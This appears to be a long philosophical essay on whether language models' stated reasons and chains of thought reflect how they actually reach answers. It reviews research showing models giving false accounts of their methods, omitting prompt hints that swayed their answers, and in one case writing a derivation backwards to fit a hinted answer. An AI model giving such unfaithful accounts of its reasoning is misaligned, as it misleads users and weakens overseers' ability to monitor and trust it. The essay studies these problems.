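When a model rejects a step from its own proof, we can't tell from its two conflicting answers how it came to write the step. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, compared a model's account of how it did one small sum with what had happened inside the network. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method children learn at school. It said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. The answer and the arithmetic in the explanation are both correct, but the researchers found a different process in the network.

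### Two paths to 95

One path in the network estimates the size of the sum. Parts that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a part that stands for "the sum is near 92". Another path handles only the last digits. The final 6 and 9 together activate something like an entry in an addition table, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Both paths support 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5.

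To check whether Haiku used a different method in conversation than for a bare sum, the researchers also traced how it produced 95 in the conversation. They found the same paths.

### How the researchers traced and tested the paths

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the neurons, made of 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning. To find out what the addition features do, the researchers gave Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, left out the weak connections, and grouped features with similar roles.

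The resulting diagram describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a final 6, the last-digit path largely shut down but the estimate stayed mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as one would expect if it were now adding 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 plus 6 would suggest, so this explanation doesn't always predict the exact digits.

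In another test, which used a scientific citation, Haiku predicted the year 1995 after "Polymer, 36". This is right for volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960 (1959 + 36 = 1995). The "6 plus 9" feature was active here too, and when the researchers replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" couldn't explain this. Haiku applies the same arithmetic to bare sums and to citations, which is some evidence of what Shea calls a non-content-specific computation.

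Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The substitute reproduces the network's activity imperfectly. The method also takes the network's attention as given, so it can't explain why the network combined the tokens it did. These limits leave strong evidence that these two paths contributed to 95, but much weaker evidence that nothing else did.

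### Could Haiku have carried the 1 after all?

In this sum, carrying the 1 makes the answer 95 rather than 85, and the estimate has the same effect by favouring numbers in the nineties. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also mention a part of the network that favours sums ending in 95, and compare working out one digit and then two with the way people carry. Haiku could therefore be said to carry in its own way, but its explanation includes a definite intermediate result, a 1 that moves from the ones column to the tens, and no such result appears in the paths the researchers traced.

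Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes models with separate groups of neurons for each digit of the answer, and *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used probes to read carries from the internal activity of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. To find out whether models use such carries, researchers have tried changing them. In 34 + 52, for example, nothing is carried and the answer is 86. If a model uses carries and a researcher switches one on, the answer should become 96.

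*MIB* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind on a Llama model, and at first it seemed to work. But in the paired sums, the carry was always tied to the tens digit of the answer, so the researchers had probably been swapping the digit instead of the carry. With randomly chosen sums, the experiment failed completely. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried it on Olmo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Probes could read the carries, but changing them produced exactly the predicted answer in only 8 of 64 pairs of sums for the fully trained model, and in 1 of 64 for an earlier version. A simpler way of swapping activity never worked. Dalton points out that the model may store carries in a form these methods can't change, so the result doesn't prove that it has none.

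### Two good arguments for the same answer

Haiku's explanation amounts to this argument:

36 + 59 = (30 + 50) + (6 + 9) = 80 + 15 = 95

It is sound, and anyone who follows it has a good reason to believe that the sum is 95. But the process that the researchers found can also be written as an argument:

1. 36 lies between 35 and 39, and 59 lies between 55 and 60, so the sum lies between 90 and 99.
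2. 6 + 9 ends in 5, so the sum ends in 5.
3. Among ten consecutive whole numbers, only one ends in 5.
4. So the sum is 95.

This argument is also sound. It is tidier than the network's computation, which adds up degrees of support for many numbers and doesn't use exact limits like 90 and 99. Still, the argument shows that the estimate and the last digit together determine the sum.

Haiku performed an inference, in the undemanding sense used here, when it used the size and last digits of the two numbers to get 95. It justified the conclusion when it wrote out the carrying argument. Both the process and the argument are good, but the argument didn't produce the answer. So a model can state a good reason for an answer without holding the answer for that reason.

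As far as the carrying argument goes, Haiku has propositional but not doxastic justification, like Ingrid, who ignored good evidence that a neighbourhood was dangerous and believed it because of a black cat. But unlike the cat, which had no bearing on the danger, Haiku's estimate and last digit were a good basis for its answer, even though Haiku described a different basis in its explanation.

The two methods can produce the same mistake. Haiku would probably have answered 85 if its estimate had been about ten too low, and a pupil who forgets to carry gets the same answer. A teacher who trusted Haiku's explanation would then correct a step that Haiku never took.

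### Three verdicts on one sum

Suppose that Haiku believes the sum is 95. For a reliabilist, that belief is justified if the process that produced it gives the right answer for nearly all two-digit sums, and the mistaken explanation doesn't change that. But the claim "I carried the 1" comes from a different process, so on this view its justification depends on how often Haiku's descriptions of its own methods are true. Haiku could therefore be justified in believing that the sum is 95 without being justified in believing that it carried the 1.

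*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a system knows addition only if a mechanism of fixed size can add numbers of any length. An electronic adder that needs more parts for every extra digit computes sums correctly but doesn't know addition by this standard. Even getting every two-digit sum right wouldn't show whether Haiku meets it.

Some internalists require a believer to have access to its reasons. If being able to write out a reason counts as access, the carrying argument gave Haiku an excellent reason to believe the answer was 95. But Haiku didn't answer 95 because of that argument, and its explanation left out the estimate that its answer did depend on. These internalists should therefore say that Haiku had a justification available but that its belief wasn't justified when it answered. Writing out the carrying argument might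 change that, if Haiku then continued to believe the answer was 95 because of it.

Boghossian's taking condition is harder to satisfy. It requires Haiku to have taken the estimate and the last digit to support 95, and to have answered 95 because of that. In the paths that the researchers traced, the two kinds of support add up, but none of the features they describe represents the fact that together they determine the answer. Haiku's written explanation does present its premises as supporting 95, but Haiku wrote it after answering. By this standard, the evidence indicates that Haiku didn't infer the answer. A defender of the condition could say that the taking happened in a part of the network that the method missed, but nobody has found it there.

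### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists use the word confabulation for false accounts of oneself that the speaker believes. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares models' explanations with those of patients with certain brain lesions, who sincerely give plausible but false reasons for what they did. Healthy people do something similar. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

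In a later experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people looked at two photographs and chose the more attractive face, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had turned down.

Critics thought Nisbett and Wilson had concluded too much. Seeing the effect of position requires comparing the choices of many shoppers, which no single shopper could do. Position may also have worked indirectly, if people looked at the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer whichever they saw last. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to while solving a problem, but that their reports become unreliable when they have to reconstruct causes they never attended to. For example, someone who adds 36 and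 59 on paper can usually say whether they carried a 1.

So a false explanation doesn't show that a model fails to know the sum, unless we want to say the same about people. But this comparison with people doesn't show that the model's explanation is true. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a convincing rationale is evidence that a model can produce rationales, and that further evidence is needed to show that the rationale identifies what led to the decision.

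### What does "how did you get that?" ask for?

Haiku may have taken the question as a request for a method that works, which is often all a teacher wants when asking a pupil how they got an answer. Choi argues that "why did you say that?" is usually a request for reasons that make sense of an answer, and that people don't reply to it by describing their neurons. If the question is read as a request for a proof, Haiku's explanation is a correct reply.

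Haiku could have written that the sum was somewhere in the nineties and had to end in 5. That is just as easy to understand as its explanation about carrying, much closer to the truth, and not the list of activations that Choi rightly says nobody wants. Haiku also wrote in the first person and the past tense, so on the ordinary reading its explanation was a false claim about what it had done.

For this sum, the false claim hardly matters, because anyone can check the carrying argument, and its soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. Such a claim matters more when people rely on a system's explanation to decide whether to trust an answer they can't check, or to predict where the system will go wrong.

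Some of Haiku's explanations are closer to the truth. Lindsey and colleagues described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances and explained that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The description didn't contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were active in the network. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem instead. The stated reason was therefore at least part of what caused the original answer. A doctor who read only Haiku's explanations of the sum and the patient's case couldn't tell which was accurate.

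### Can models report their own computations?

Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and separately learned to do the sums as training adjusted its weights. If so, we should also expect some models to explain a method well but be unable to carry it out reliably. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes this for multiplication.

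Even an accurate report might not come from introspection. A newer model that had read about Haiku's two paths could repeat the description when asked how it adds. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective, adapted from Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). First, the report has to be accurate. Second, it has to depend causally on the internal state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. Third, that influence has to stay inside the network, which excludes a model that draws conclusions from its own earlier text. Fourth, the model has to represent its own state before it describes it. Haiku's explanation about carrying fails the first condition, and the model that had read about Haiku would fail the second.

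In one kind of experiment, researchers add a pattern for some concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices an injected thought. Some Claude models noticed on a fair number of trials and rarely reported a thought that wasn't there. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that such models only notice that something is unusual. They added trials that left the internal activity alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had done well on the original task, but they often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third option, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the original task doesn't show that models can introspect. *A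 mechanistic study of language model introspection* is more favourable. It found that internal changes caused the reports and that the network processed information about its state before it answered.

Reports about how a model makes decisions are closer to the case of the sum. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose flats, holidays and other things according to randomly generated preferences, such as how much natural light matters compared with quiet. The models then reported how much weight they gave each factor. The correlation between the reported and learned weights was about 0.5, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and further training made the reports more accurate. Because the preferences were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from what people usually want. But as Singh and colleagues note, the models may have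 stored a fact about their preferences during training and recalled it later, without observing their decisions as they made them.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, asked models to predict the results of causal interventions. In one task, the researchers took a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of the network's internal activity with activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. In another, they gave the network a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and recorded how its answer depended on the hint. They then trained two models to predict these results for Qwen3-8B, one of which was a copy of Qwen3-8B itself. A prediction counted as correct only if it was right both about whether the answer would change and about what it would be:

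| Model making the predictions | Changed internal activity | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that a hint would affect the answer only 8.6% of the time, although hints did so in roughly half of the cases. After training, it predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, which suggests that being the same model gave it some advantage. But the advantage might come only from similar internal activity. In a related task, the more a model's activity resembled another model's, the better it described that model's features. Li and colleagues also kept the original Qwen fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so strictly speaking the copy was explaining the model as it was before this training.

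Nobody seems to have tried this on addition, but researchers could raise Haiku's estimate by ten, leave the last digit alone, and ask it to predict its own answer. If it could report how it adds, it should predict 105. If it knew only the method it described, it would have no reason to expect anything but 95. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) suggests checking whether the network uses the same internal structure to make a decision and to report on it, a test that doesn't depend on the content of the report. For Haiku, that would mean checking whether the features that produced 95 also helped produce its explanation.

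## Reasoning models: do the written steps support the answer?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it answered first and explained afterwards, so the explanation couldn't have produced the answer. A reasoning model writes its steps before it answers, so the steps become part of its input and the answer may depend on them.

If the steps form a good argument, they support the answer however the model reached it, just as the carrying method supports 95. Whether the model holds the answer because of that argument is a separate issue. People who discuss it often treat three questions as one: whether the model needs to write steps at all, whether their content affects the answer, and whether they accurately describe what determined the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. Basing concerns the second question, because a model bases its answer on the steps only if their content leads it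 to that answer.

Steps can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose a juror dislikes the defendant and therefore looks only for evidence of guilt. The evidence she finds convinces her to convict, but if she gives it as her whole explanation, she leaves out the dislike that made her look for it.

### Why a model may need to write steps

In a single pass, a language model processes text through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. Imagine a thousand numbered boxes, each containing the number of another box. A model has to start at box 1, follow the numbers 500 times and name the box it reaches. It can't identify the tenth box in the sequence until it knows what is in the ninth, so unless the network finds a shortcut, it runs out of layers long before the end. If it writes down each number as it goes, each new pass can continue from the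 last one, and the number of dependent steps can grow with the length of the text. Millière and Buckner cite mathematical work showing that written steps let models solve serial problems that no single pass can solve. They compare this to a person writing a proof on a scratchpad and using each line to get the next, but warn that a model might not use its text this way.

Many questions don't require written steps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared the accuracy of small models with and without them. On simple logical puzzles, written steps raised the score of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 65.4% to 89.6%. On questions about whether an action is socially acceptable, the same model scored 89.8% without steps and 88.6% with them. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score on spotting anachronisms fell from 77.6% to 67.2% when it wrote steps.

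### Dots and borrowed steps

A model could also need to write something even if what it writes is meaningless. In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and colleagues had models write rows of dots instead of steps, and Quanta Magazine reports that the dots could replace a readable chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that dots let models solve problems they had failed at before, particularly after detailed training.

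Each dot gives the network another position where it can calculate, so it can do more work in parallel. But a dot looks the same whatever the network has calculated, so it can't carry the contents of the ninth box into the next pass. Dots should help with problems that a network can split into parallel parts, but not with problems like the boxes.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tried steps that belonged to a different problem. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search program called A* solved each maze and kept a record of the squares it considered, and these records served as the written steps. One network learned from mazes and solutions alone. Another also had the correct records, and another had records that the researchers had shuffled between mazes. Each network saw 500,000 mazes. The table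 gives the share of new mazes that each one solved:

| Training data | Mazes of the same kind | Mazes with long corridors | Open, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Shuffled records | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The network trained on shuffled records never wrote a valid record for the maze it was given, yet it did about as well as the one trained on correct records, or better. Even a network trained on correct records could solve a maze without writing valid steps. On the hardest mazes in one test, which needed longer records than any in its training data, only about half of its correct solutions followed a valid record. Mixing correct and shuffled records in the training data lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share of shuffled records approached 100%. The researchers suggest that the steps need to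 be consistent more than meaningful.

However, the shuffling took place during training, so the network could learn that the record had nothing to do with the maze. The experiment shows that a network can benefit from writing irrelevant steps, but not that a network trained on relevant steps ignores them. Testing that requires changing or removing steps a model has written and checking whether its answer changes.

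In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley measured the effect of individual steps in leading open reasoning models. Quanta Magazine reports that between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the models' answers to mathematics questions, and that removing half of the steps hardly lowered accuracy.

That leaves 40% to 70% of the steps with more than a minimal effect. Even a step with a minimal effect may have contributed to the answer. If you solve an equation and then check your solution, deleting the check won't change your answer, but the check still gave you another reason to believe it. Barez and colleagues point out that networks often have several routes to the same result, so when researchers block one, another takes over. A model may write that 12 × 12 = 144 and conclude that the square root of 144 is 12, but still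 answer 12 when the step is missing. People can also hold a belief for two reasons when either would be enough. If the belief survives losing one of them, that shows the person didn't need that reason, but it doesn't show that the belief was never based on it.

Sometimes a reader can tell from the text alone that a written step had no influence on the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12. It miscalculates the third side as 16, then adds 13 instead and gets the correct perimeter of 30. Using 16 would have given 33. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation.

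### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought accurately reports how a model reached its answer. They add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 this way by rearranging multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on new questions. Barez and colleagues report that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern. The explanations supported whichever option the models chose, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

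Those were not reasoning models. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added a hint to the question, such as "the answer is C", and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude acknowledged the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In a separate study by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. Reasoning models may therefore give fuller reports than ordinary ones, but a single model's rate can vary a good deal between studies.

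A model that leaves out a hint may still describe the rest of its reasoning correctly, but Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which the written calculation was also misleading. They gave Haiku a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and Haiku wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which leads to 4. They traced the activity inside the network and found that Haiku had worked backwards from the 4 to the 0.8, so the answer wasn't based on the calculation.

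Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling a chain unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. No short text can describe everything that goes on in a network, so a chain may be incomplete without being false. They repeated the hint test on open models, telling them, for example, that a Stanford professor thought the answer was C. By the usual measure, at least 80% of the small models' chains were unfaithful. Yet when they replaced those chains with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, which is evidence that some of the chains affected the answers. In another test, they trained a model to forget one written step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. Whether a chain passes can depend on the test used. Google's Gemma did relatively well on the dots test and badly on the forgetting test,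 while Meta's Llama models showed the opposite pattern.

Zaman and Srivastava also separated two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the chain that the model writes without the hint, and c_h the chain that it writes with it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over many questions:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

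effect through the chain = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The researchers measure the direct effect by showing the model the hint with the old chain. They measure the effect through the chain by giving the model the new chain without the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%, which rises to 35% when they add only the hint, or to 40% when they swap only the chain. The direct effect is then 25 percentage points, and the effect through the chain is 30.

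Chains that didn't mention the professor's hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer in all three small models, on every set of questions. When the hint was in formatting code that gave the answer away, the direct effect was usually larger. The results were less clear for Qwen-3-32B, the study's only reasoning model. With hints in formatting code, its chains made the hinted answer less likely.

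When the hint does affect the answer through the written steps, the model resembles the juror. The hint influenced which steps it wrote, but its answer still rests partly on them. That doesn't make the answer justified. The researchers chose the hinted answer at random from the options the model had originally rejected, so it was often wrong, and steps that lead to a wrong answer must contain a mistake or a gap.

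Zaman and Srivastava also argue, less convincingly, that single chains are often just incomplete. They let the models try each question many times, and after sixteen attempts Gemma had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its attempts would already have a chance of 1 − 0.87^16, or about 89%, of mentioning it at least once in sixteen. It would still omit the hint from 87% of its attempts, too often for its written steps to be a reliable account of what influenced its answers.

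### Answers that come before the steps

Hints are an artificial influence, but even in ordinary use a model might already have an answer when it starts writing, so that the steps don't determine it. Cox and colleagues looked for such answers in five small models, using four kinds of yes-or-no question. The prompt asked the models to think step by step, though they weren't reasoning models.

The researchers recorded the network's activity just before the first step. Using 500 questions of each kind, they averaged the activity that came before a final "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. This gave them a direction in the network's activity to use as a probe. The more closely the activity on a new question pointed in that direction, the more strongly the probe predicted "yes". They measured the probe's success by AUC, the probability that a randomly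 chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Question | Lowest AUC among the five models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Does this fit the description? (logical puzzles) | 0.688 | 0.878 |

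The probes did worst on the logical puzzles, where writing steps generally helped the models most. This makes sense if the models worked out many of those answers as they wrote.

The probe for Gemma 2 9B must have detected which answer the model was leaning toward, not just which answer was correct. The model answered 87.8% of the anachronism questions correctly, and the probe had an AUC of 0.999. A probe that detected only the correct answer would have matched the model's answer most of the time, but it would have failed to predict the model's mistakes and scored much lower.

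To test whether this signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues pushed the network's activity towards "yes" or "no" while the model wrote. This often turned correct answers into wrong ones, and more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction did. Some models then stated false facts that supported the new answer. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player. Others stated the facts correctly but gave an answer that contradicted them. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues had another AI model classify these chains. In a random sample of 200, 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 had true premises that didn't, and 108 had both faults. Over half were therefore muddled, as one might expect after any strong disturbance of a network.

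The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly. As they acknowledge, the experiment therefore doesn't show that an early leaning normally influences the answer.

Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment with one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering the model's activations hardly ever changed its answer. They suspect that reasoning models settle their answers mostly while writing out their steps. One model isn't enough to establish this, but the main results are better evidence about ordinary models that think aloud on request than about reasoning models.

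### Guessing first and checking later

Mathematicians often guess a result before they can prove it, and nobody thinks that makes the proof a sham. An early leaning towards an answer is compatible with reasoning if the later steps could still overturn it. If a mathematician would drop her guess on finding a counterexample, she is checking it, and once she has a proof, she can believe the result because of the proof. If she would keep the guess whatever she found, the proof is a post-hoc rationalisation.

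In two further experiments, Cox and colleagues altered the written steps. When they replaced the steps with dots, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the steps. The researchers also had GPT-5 edit the steps slightly so that they implied the opposite answer. The models then changed between 52% and 78% of their answers about anachronisms, but only 10% to 38% of their answers about social behaviour. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the models had them before writing the steps but could give them up.

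A model can give up an answer without checking it, though. All the original answers in this experiment were correct and the edited steps were wrong, so a model that checked carefully would have noticed the mistake and kept its answer, while one that followed any text it was given would have changed its answer every time. To show that a model checks its early answers, researchers would also need to start from wrong answers and see whether sound steps correct them.

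It is hard to tell from the wording of a chain whether the answer came before the steps. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, studied a case where it did. Developers sometimes give a model a question and its answer and have it write the steps in between, as training material for other models. Peng and colleagues measured how much seeing the answer reduced the model's uncertainty about each next word. When they told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, fewer of the answer's words appeared in the steps, but the choice of each word depended even more on the answer. They compare this with what happens when people try not to think of something. Models trained on such steps scored up to 10 percentage points lower than models trained on steps written to follow an abstract outline.

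### Should we call the steps reasoning?

Subbarao Kambhampati's group, which ran the maze experiments, thinks we should not call a model's intermediate steps "reasoning" or "thinking". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that these names give people unfounded confidence in the answers. They ask whether the question and the steps together lead to the solution in some logical way, not whether models reason as humans do. They think the studies that can check this rigorously show that the question and steps often don't lead to the solution in this way. Their argument doesn't cover explanations that a model writes after answering, or the instructions it sends to tools.

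Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that the length of a reasoning chain is a poor sign of how much thought a problem needs. A network trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long chains when the grid had no walls at all, and sometimes ran out of space. They are just as sceptical about the moments when DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha". A person might say this on realising something, but they hold that the model has no internal state that could change in this way, since its next pass differs only by one more word of input. This goes too far, because the network's activity as it writes "aha" might register that a calculation has failed, and later passes can use that activity through attention. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether this happens.

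Kambhampati and colleagues tentatively suggest that the steps are an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer, given the question and the added text) > P(correct answer, given the question alone)

This can be true even if people can't understand the added text. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the text is like mumbling to yourself to jog your memory, where the words you use hardly matter. His group also points out that an earlier version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed English and Chinese in its steps, and that accuracy fell when the company trained it to write readable English.

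But the inequality also holds for good reasoning. A student who first proves a useful lemma is more likely to solve the problem, and the lemma is still part of her reasoning. A serial problem like the one with the boxes requires text that carries results from one pass to the next. A model might write that text in a code that nobody can read. The chain would then be useless as a report, but its content would still lead the model to the answer.

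Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that the model that solved the unit distance problem "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone can look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary can contain an excellent argument for the result, but it is poor evidence of which steps led the model there.

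Barez and colleagues take a position between these two. For a chain to be faithful, they require that the conclusion depend on its steps, and that the steps disclose all the critical causes and meet the standards of good reasoning. They acknowledge that an accurate report of bad reasoning is still accurate, so the last condition seems out of place. They accept the use of chains of thought but object to treating them as explanations without further tests. They estimate that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on the subject made central claims that depend on the chain accurately describing what happens inside the model.

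Barez and colleagues defend asking this of models even though people often misreport their own reasons. They argue that we can check what human experts tell us against documents and other evidence, and that we can examine the inside of a network in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

Barez and colleagues disagree with Zaman and Srivastava less than the papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete chain can be informative. The main difference is that Barez and colleagues want evidence from those who would rely on a chain as an explanation, while Zaman and Srivastava want it from those who would dismiss one.

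For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model's written steps describe how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues mention a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can still use that explanation to check the diagnosis. If the medicine is correct and fits the patient, the explanation supports the diagnosis, even though it misdescribes how the model reached it.

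### What behavioural tests miss

*“Reasoning” models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, compares this research with the philosophy of inference. Most faithfulness studies cover only which outputs a model gives for which inputs. Philosophers have been more interested in the connection inside the thinker, who interprets the evidence in a certain way and draws the conclusion because of that interpretation. Boghossian's taking condition requires such a connection.

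The difference matters because a model could do well on the behavioural tests without seeing any connection between its steps and its answer. Suppose a model always copies its answer from the last line of its chain and has also learned to mention every hint. Deleting the chain would leave it nothing to copy, and changing the last line would change its answer. Its reports might leave nothing out. But it would still copy the last line if none of the earlier steps supported it.

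A more revealing test would keep the last line and alter the earlier steps so that they no longer support it. A model that draws its conclusion because of those steps should then hesitate or look for the mistake. This test would still be behavioural, and a model might pass it by recognising the usual signs of a bad argument. To test for the taking condition itself, researchers could probe the model for a signal that the steps support the answer, then switch that signal off and see whether the model still draws the conclusion.

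According to the talk, the philosophical tradition may demand too much of inference. On a less demanding account, such as Buckner's, a model could infer an answer from its steps without representing that the steps support it. Even on that account, the model that copies its last line would not be inferring its answer, because it ignores how the steps fit together.

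## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by machine but not read by people

The steps a model writes can be a good argument for an answer even when they don't show how the model reached it, but they still need to be checked. In November 2026, computers checked a proof that no person had read. The proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had raised in 1859.

The zeta function takes a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part, and returns another complex number. The inputs for which it returns zero determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these inputs, apart from the negative even numbers, have a real part of 1/2.

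### Seventeen million lines

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November. He published it in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can check, with a four-page note instead of a paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that it has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results proved along the way), with no explanatory comments. A prose version is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had originally said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later called that figure a joke.

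The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used to count the solutions of certain equations. The method uses a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repetitions. If it is zero m times at each of N solutions, then N is at most d/m, so a polynomial of degree 1,000 that is zero 50 times at each solution allows at most 20 solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Maier explains that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for imitating one, a very long chain of constructions called theta lifts. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the note, in which Alpöge writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

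The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had not read the proof either. Their confidence came from checking that the formal statement was the right one, that the files compiled, that the code proved that statement, and that the proof was valid.

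### What a proof checker checks

A complete Lean proof can be very short:

```
theorem slippery (P Q R : Prop) (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : Q → R) (h3 : P) : R := by
  have h4 : Q := h1 h3
  exact h2 h4
```

The first line states the theorem. P, Q and R can be any statements, such as "it rained", "the streets are wet" and "the streets are slippery". The theorem assumes that P implies Q (h1), that Q implies R (h2) and that P is true (h3). The R after the last colon is the conclusion to be proved. The second line applies h1 to h3 to get Q, which it labels h4. The third line applies h2 to h4 to get R.

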